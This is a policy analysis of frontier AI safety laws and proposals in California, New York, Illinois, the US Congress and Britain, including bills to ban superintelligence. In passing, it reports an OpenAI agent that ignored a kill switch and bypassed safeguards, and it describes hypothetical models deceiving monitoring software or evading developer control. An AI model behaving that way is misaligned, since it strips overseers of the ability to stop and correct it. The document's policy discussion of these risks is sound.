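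Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, count towards SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be over the threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of the text, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

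- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so a military project could fall outside it even if it created the same danger.

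SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to have a safety framework that describes how they decide that a capability is dangerous, what precautions they take, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect model weights from theft. The framework must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

The company sets its own danger thresholds, but it must then follow its framework. If it promised in the framework to pause training when a model reached a certain capability, continuing to train it would break the law. The company could change the promise, however, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which for a company with revenue of $500 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act.

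Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They must report a model that deceives them to get round controls, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

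These conditions could exclude serious incidents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so the loss of control would not have been reportable on its own. OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived the company and how much that deception raised the risk of catastrophe.

The public will learn little about individual incidents. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

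SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. A court can order a company to stop retaliating against a protected employee, but the statute does not provide for a similar order to stop training a model.

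Two other California bills proposed outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, while AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. In those versions, neither bill would have created a power to halt training. Searches up to early December 2026 found no evidence that either had become law.

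### Signed but not yet in effect: New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the version legislators passed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as bringing the act closer to California's SB 53. The amended act has the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

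New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If a developer covered by both laws discovered on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 that its model had been deceiving the monitoring software in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, it would have to tell New York by Thursday morning but could wait until 19 January to tell California. Penalties in New York rise to $3 million for a second or later violation.

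The RAISE Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of the regulator, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not what its model can do. A developer could therefore meet the requirement even if its model were extremely dangerous.

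Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The annual audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start on 1 January 2028. A state disclosure requirement and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

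Large developers will have to send Illinois regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, as they already do in California. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Reports are due within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

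An Illinois auditor could discover that a company had skipped tests it had promised in its framework, whereas California's officials see summaries that companies write about themselves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises rules on what auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish. But each company writes its own framework, so it could pass an audit by following a weak one.

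Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because users in these states can access the developers' models. That is true of companies that sell to the public, but the hypothetical company that automates its own research has no users. Because it also has no revenue, it would avoid the requirements for audits, a published framework and New York's filing. If it trained its model in New York, it would have to report the hidden activity in August on the same condition as in California, and it would again face no fine for not reporting.

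### Voluntary: the federal government's tests and the White House Accord

In spring 2026 the White House came close to proposing a stronger rule. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed officials. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in an administration that had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. By early May the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before some frontier models were released. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new medicines.

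President Trump took a voluntary approach instead in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June. The order directs agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

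A developer that declines does not violate the order. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't use the voluntary scheme as a legal basis for licences. The clause doesn't stop Congress from creating a licensing system or remove powers that other statutes already give agencies. News reports have therefore overstated the order's effect by describing it as ruling out mandatory licences.

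The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal testing body. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it has no general right to see a model and depends on agreements with developers for access. National Law Review describes its tests as unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI has little money for its importance. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a draft federal AI law, puts its appropriation at $15 million. The draft would authorise $100 million a year, which Congress would have to provide separately, and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal civil service scale. In October, Britain promised its institute an additional £120 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $156 million, or about ten times CAISI's appropriation, although it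 may cover several years.

The White House still has influence that CAISI lacks. In September it reportedly persuaded companies to temporarily withhold new models from the British institute, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's models. Such interventions can delay a release, but developers can't predict them as they could a published rule.

On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments limits the development of superintelligence. The audit commitment overlaps with Illinois law, which will require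 large developers to undergo outside audits from 2028.

### Proposed: the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and kill switches

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write detailed rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to check developers' work. Loss of control would count as an incident even if no one died or was injured, so the bill would cover more cases than the state laws do.

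The bill's text, also from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training, security and evaluation. A duty based on spending instead of revenue could apply to a company like the invented one, which sells nothing but pays for an enormous training run.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The new version would require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Officials would know more about companies that use AI to build AI, but these requirements alone would not let them halt the work.

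Anthropic is promoting a bill that would create a power to stop a model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on Politico's reporting, describes outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, who would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as companies pay financial auditors, if the payment did not affect their independence.

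If an evaluator found that a model was likely to help someone release a biological weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. The judge could halt it only if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. These figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the dangers covered are similar: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

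The threshold refers to a risk, so nobody would have to wait for 50 casualties. A judge would also protect companies from a president who wanted to block a favoured firm's competitor. But judges would have to weigh uncertain predictions about new technology, and the reported terms set no deadline for a ruling. The reported power also covers only release. If a model were likely to escape its developer's control, the company could lose the case and still use the model internally, where the escape might begin.

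Another clause would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from ordering a developer to stop releasing its model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in facing a single regulator with a high threshold, but it would also be accepting a power that no state law now grants. Its spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and pointed out that the company had advocated them openly since June.

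Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown first, and the courts would hear any appeal afterwards. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, courts would have to decide whether a shutdown order was also an order to stop releasing a model, a kind of order only Commerce could obtain.

A shutdown order is useful only if the shutdown works. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several safeguards before people stopped it manually. The bill's requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down may therefore matter more than the secretary's power to order a shutdown. Neither bill goes as far as the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence.

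The table applies the four questions to these rules and proposals.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Stage | Power to forbid or stop | Loss of control or superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | From the start of training, including internal use | None over training or release | Names evading control as a catastrophic risk |
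| New York RAISE Act | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, with a filing before development | Forbids large developers to operate without filing, however safe or dangerous the model | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; effective 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Training a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Internal use, release and annual audits | None reported | Covers catastrophic risk, on California's model |
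| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Advanced cyber capability | Before release to trusted partners | None | Neither |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | A company's signature | Internal controls and audits | None | Only in its title, as far as reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House; sponsor rewriting it | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, audits and incidents | None reported | Treats loss of control as an incident |
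| Anthropic's draft | Proposal to Congress | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release | A federal judge could halt release | Names loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House | A serious incident | After the incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Names loss of control |

### Attempts to override state law

Technology companies and the White House have repeatedly tried to replace state AI laws with a single national approach. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

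An executive order can't repeal a state statute, as Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, pointed out (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration can still pressure states. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's frontier bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

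Federal agencies have also tested legal arguments against state laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a general AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override state laws over the past year has been a statute.

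Congress could override state laws, and in June Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, but not on laws about AI use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also contained federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. Bullock, of LawAI, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its broad override of state law made it harmful overall.

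Supporters of an override argue that companies can't follow dozens of different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but that estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The argument is weaker for frontier rules because only three states have them, their definitions are similar, and a developer could meet every reporting deadline by following the shortest.

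The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower than the June draft. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum. For example, a federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. It would be harder to decide which law was more protective if a state had stricter audit rules but weaker reporting rules.

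Trahan has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. Like the bills to ban superintelligence, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to set the agenda, but they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump. State legislatures may act sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

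## Bills that would prohibit superintelligence

Two bills would go much further than the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois by making it a crime to build a superintelligence, though neither is close to becoming law. Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the British Parliament, would also give the Home Secretary new powers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress, would create a government department and halt work on the most advanced models until the department is ready.

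ControlAI wrote the British text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Searches up to early December 2026 found no copy printed by Parliament, so the details below come from the draft. At least one important clause, the definition of superintelligence, seems to have survived almost unchanged. The introduced bill's version, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Other clauses may have changed more.

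### What the British bill would make a crime

Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to intentionally work to develop a superintelligence, to recklessly risk developing one, or to help someone else develop one. Clause 9 forbids anyone to deploy or operate a superintelligence, and clause 14 forbids automated AI research even if the researchers have no interest in superintelligence.

A laboratory that deliberately set out to build a superintelligence could not defend itself by arguing that the system was meant to cure cancer, that the laboratory had followed a voluntary safety code throughout, or that the project was a sideline to other research.

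Recklessness would be easier to prove against a company that ignored the precautions the Home Secretary must prescribe. These include filtering dangerous material out of training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward a model for skills such as hacking. A breach materially connected with the risk of building a superintelligence would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company could point to extra precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence, but not to those meant to contain one, such as a secure facility.

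The offence of automating AI research and the provisions on precursor skills would have no effect until the Home Secretary specifies in regulations what they cover. The draft requires the Home Secretary to make these regulations but sets no deadline. The act would come into force three months after royal assent, so the general ban on developing superintelligence could apply for some time before the more precise ban on automated research.

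The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so ministries and the armed forces could not build a superintelligence either. This is unusual, since most countries with comprehensive AI laws exempt military uses.

The bill contains a cross-referencing error. Clause 20 sets the fine for ignoring the precautions, but it cites clause 13(7), which is about reviewing the government's risk assessment, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. MPs could easily fix this in committee if the bill got that far.

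### How British officials would find and stop a project

The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply or control computing power, giving priority to the largest. Each designated company would have to record its customers' names, how much computing power they received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. Officials could ask for these records at any time, in addition to the regular reports on capacity and large customers.

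If the hypothetical company that automates its own research rented 100,000 chips from a cloud provider, it would probably appear in the provider's next return. If it owned the chips, officials would have less information. They could still designate the company, because the draft covers anyone who "controls" computing power, and they would then learn the size of its data centre. But there would be no outside supplier to question how the company used it.

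Officials could then send inspectors to designated suppliers without suspecting an offence. To inspect a company with no monitoring duties, they would need reasonable grounds to suspect illegal development or automated research. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and run the company's models. They would need the Home Secretary's authority, but the draft doesn't require a court warrant.

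A suspension notice could order a company to stop an activity or stop using particular systems or chips. The Home Secretary would need to believe, on reasonable grounds, that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity or use would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for the notice, whereas emergency directions expire after six months unless the Home Secretary renews them. The draft also creates no right of appeal against the notice, so a company that thought it unjustified would probably have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a minister has acted lawfully.

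The Home Secretary could delegate these enforcement powers to another public authority. Britain's AI Security Institute, which now needs companies' permission to test their models, might become a regulator this way, although the draft doesn't name it.

### Work done abroad and the duty to seek a treaty

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity qualifies if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place there. A British court could convict researchers in London who designed and managed a training run in an American data centre. An executive in California who directed or funded a project in London could also be guilty.

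But work done wholly abroad would not be an offence. If Google moved the London team and all its managers to California, they could continue the same project without breaking British law. OpenAI and Anthropic could build a superintelligence in San Francisco without committing an offence, so long as their British offices had no substantial part in it. Operating the finished system in Britain would be a crime, but by then the danger the bill is meant to prevent would already exist.

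Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, accepts that a national law doesn't stop someone from building superintelligence elsewhere, and says international agreements are the only way to deal with that problem (Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*). ControlAI's draft bill would therefore require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to persuade other states to join.

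The British government can't guarantee that other countries will sign a treaty, so the draft also gives it duties that it could fulfil. It would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on superintelligence in each half of the year. It would also have to report to Parliament on the negotiations every year, and set out its negotiating objectives in the first report. At home, it would have to prepare plans in case someone built a superintelligence anyway, and test them at least every six months.

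### How the American pause would work

The American bill would pause the training and modification of advanced systems, generally those above 10^25 operations. During the pause, companies also could not release any such system that was not already available. The pause would end only when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, according to The Standard.

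This condition could make the pause much longer than its supporters intend, and a pause with no end date is hard to distinguish from a ban. A president who disliked the department could be slow to nominate a secretary, and Congress could underfund it. Opponents of regulation would then be prolonging the pause, and they might have to help build the department to end it. The sponsors may welcome that incentive.

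The ban on modification could also prevent some safety repairs. If a company discovered that a model already on sale would help users design a virus, it could withdraw the model or block certain requests with separate software, but retraining the model to refuse would apparently be illegal during the pause. None of the published accounts mentions an exception for such repairs.

After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced systems, and approval for each model before deploying it. The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycle and inspect them for dangerous capabilities. Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. If someone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

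This system would license models up to a limit and ban those above it. In Britain, companies could train ordinary models without permission if they took the prescribed precautions, whereas in the United States they would need permission in advance for every advanced model.

The bill would also make it American policy to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate gives no timetable for this, unlike the British draft, which includes meetings every six months. The president would therefore have more freedom to decide how actively to pursue the policy.

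### Prison, fines and confiscation

| Penalty | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Up to life for building or operating a superintelligence, or for automating AI research; up to two years for defying an inspector or a notice | Up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law |
| Companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines | A "corporate death penalty"; companies could lose their authorisation to operate |
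| Property | The court must confiscate relevant models, data and hardware and normally have them destroyed | Possible forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets |
| Future work | No ban from the industry | A ten-year ban from the industry for some individuals |

A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion could face a British fine of up to £3.65 billion. If it carried on, the court could add 5% of its average daily turnover, or £5 million, for each further day. The invented company might lose far more through confiscation than its maximum fine of £18 million. Read literally, the draft would have the court destroy its chips along with its models, even though the chips could be used harmlessly.

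Confiscation might not apply to automated research. The draft defines the items to confiscate as those used to develop or operate "an ASI system", its term for a superintelligence. A company convicted only of automating AI research could argue that it had never tried to build one and should keep its hardware.

Individual employees could also be liable under clause 22, which treats anyone who takes part in a company's offence as having committed it personally. To avoid conviction, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge would consider the engineer's seniority when sentencing. Separate rules could protect staff who reported an accident, provided the prescribed safety measures had been in place.

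*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September announcement from U.S. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the bill's 20-year maximum penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the sponsors' view of the danger. But inspectors can identify the materials that nuclear law covers, whereas a defendant under this bill might dispute whether the system was a superintelligence.

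### The chances of either bill becoming law

Sobel presented his bill on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual MP rather than the government. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles. Searches found no report of what happened that day. MPs usually consider such bills on a small number of Fridays, and those low on the list often get no debate, so MPs may not have reached his.

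Pinsent Masons calls it "very rare" for a private member's bill to become law, mainly because Parliament has little time for them. Mondaq adds that MPs often use these bills to raise awareness and put pressure on the government. By that standard, Sobel's bill has had some success. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake also planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

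The American bills are still in committee, S. 5493 in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and H.R. 10538 in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Most bills in Congress get no further. In recent Congresses, fewer than one bill in twenty has become law under its own number, although leaders sometimes insert the text of others into larger packages. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, after both versions lapse.

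His prospects will then be better, but still poor. In September, the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban to be their top priority from the first day. But the bill comes from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats have their own plans. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported it, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate in the Senate. The bill would then face President Trump's veto.

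### Why the governments object, and what supporters reply

The British government has said little in public about why it refused to back a ban, beyond calling it the wrong approach. On the day Sobel presented the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still open to narrower measures against national security risks. Those measures followed in October, with an amendment on incidents involving AI agents. Searches found no fuller statement of why ministers think a ban would be wrong, rather than premature or unenforceable, so it is hard to tell what evidence might change their minds.

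The Trump administration sees advanced AI as part of a competition with China and regards heavy regulation as a handicap. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that, before the sponsors introduced their bill, the president had announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar to lead federal policy. Vice President JD Vance has sounded more worried. He told AI companies, "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop", a remark that Miotti quotes in support of a ban, but Vance did not propose a law that would make them stop.

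In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti responds to the argument about China by saying that a superintelligence built in any country would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If that is right, a country gains nothing by winning the race. Miotti still wants an American ban to come with an international policy that deters other countries, starting with bilateral agreements. His argument persuades only those who expect loss of control, because a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence has a reason to want one first.

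Supporters also cite the companies' own promises. According to the Sanders release, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised at some point to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. The release says they have done nothing meaningful to keep those promises, and that the bill would enforce them. The charge of inaction became less fair in September, when OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for safety reasons, though the pause was voluntary and OpenAI set its length.

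Some AI company employees support the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Their support shows that some people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but too few have signed to tell what most of their colleagues think.

In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said he would rather be "safe than sorry". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. Such estimates rest on judgement because there are no past cases to count, but even a tenth of that risk would justify considerable caution. It is harder to say whether this bill would reduce the risk or move the work to another country.

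Sanders also claimed wide public support, telling senators that 46 out of 47 communities had voted to restrict or suspend data centre construction. Landes cites a lower count of about 33 successful measures out of roughly 45, and points out that voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes are therefore poor evidence of support for banning superintelligence. Sanders also cited a more relevant figure, that 81% of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI, but many of them may want something milder than a ban.

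### Prohibition proposals elsewhere

When Sobel presented his bill, he described it as the first in any G7 parliament that aimed to ban superintelligence. Searches up to early December found no similar bill in Canada or the European Parliament, though they could have missed a little-noticed proposal. Members of the European Parliament can't normally introduce legislation. They could ask the European Commission to propose a ban, but the Commission would decide whether to do so.

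ControlAI, which advised on the Sanders–Casar bill, is also promoting an alternative American bill. Miotti writes that it has shared a draft with Democratic and Republican offices in Congress. The draft would prohibit superintelligence without slowing other AI development for defence and business. It might appeal to Republicans who would never vote for the 10^25 pause or a new department. Some conservatives accept the basic idea. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed an October 2025 open letter supporting it, as did Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

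The wider movement is more united on regulation than on prohibition. Sobel writes that he belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI. Far fewer signed the letter supporting his bill, although the coalition may have had longer to collect names.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed its own limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. There, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to restrict how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. They present this as a starting point for standards that AI developers would share.

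NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the proposal's two principles. The first is a limit on the gap between machine and human intelligence, because people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system, meaning one with the goals its makers intended. The limit could rise over time. The second is a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The test at the first threshold would mainly concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

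OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and plans to publish its own progress.

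Perplexity has an advantage over puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI-3 because it depends less on the software around the model, which heavily affected GPT-6 Astra's score on that test. But it has weaknesses as a legal or industry standard. Developers would have to measure it on the same text and in the same units, and keep that text out of their training data. Later training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The score also doesn't directly show how a model compares with people, because language models already predict the next word better than people do. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

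OpenAI's first principle differs from a ban mainly in where it sets the limit. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw a system as soon as it exceeded people across most domains, whereas OpenAI accepts that systems will pass that point and considers how far beyond it they should go. In a post the same day, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and that the details of the idea would "matter a lot".

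The proposal also has no means of enforcement. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Those are good reasons for rules that bind everyone, but the company proposes shared standards among developers. Under the British bill, a company that intentionally developed a superintelligence could not use compliance with such standards as a defence.

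OpenAI makes one promise that resembles a prohibition. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and it wants every frontier developer to promise the same. But each company would judge for itself whether people were still in control. A legislature could give that judgement to a regulator, who would refuse developers permission to pass a threshold until the safeguards were good enough. This would be a licensing law, and it would also be a superintelligence rule if the regulator could refuse permission because of the danger of superintelligence.

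## Why most countries have no such law

Searches up to early December 2026 found bills to ban superintelligence in only two national legislatures, and the government opposes a ban in both countries. People give at least eight explanations for the missing laws: the country has no frontier developer, the technology doesn't exist, rules written now would be badly informed, regulators lack staff, restraint would slow growth or weaken security, existing law is enough, larger powers should act first, and companies have lobbied against rules.

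Some of these explanations, if true, would justify having no law. For example, a government would be right not to pass one if its existing statutes already prevented superintelligence. Lobbying, by contrast, may cause a bill to fail, but no minister would offer it as a good reason. A minister may also sincerely give a reason that was not the deciding one. It therefore helps to ask where laws would and would not exist if each explanation were correct.

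### No frontier developer

One argument is that a ban only matters where somebody could break it. Nearly all the companies that might build a superintelligence are in the United States and China, so by this reasoning the other 190 or so countries have nothing to ban.

A lack of frontier developers is not the main reason countries have no superintelligence law. The United States and China have such developers, and a ban would matter most there, but neither has a superintelligence rule. The European Union and South Korea have binding rules on frontier AI although their developers trail the leaders, while Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, has none.

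A country with no AI industry may have no law on superintelligence because its legislators have more urgent bills to pass. But that only makes a ban a low priority, and a ban would cost the country little because no local company would lose business. Some countries without frontier developers also have the hardware for advanced AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) noted that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had no AI-specific laws.

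Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has used a version of this argument. According to Breese, Narayan told an event at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence in this country". Britain may be unable to host the training, but researchers in London could design and direct a training run in an American data centre.

### The technology doesn't exist

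Nobody has built a superintelligence, and perhaps nobody ever will. Legislatures can't regulate every imaginable danger, so they should wait until this one exists or is clearly coming.

Expert forecasts lend this some support because they differ by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions describe similar achievements, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. The survey is also three years old, and most people in AI safety circles now expect extreme risks within a few years.

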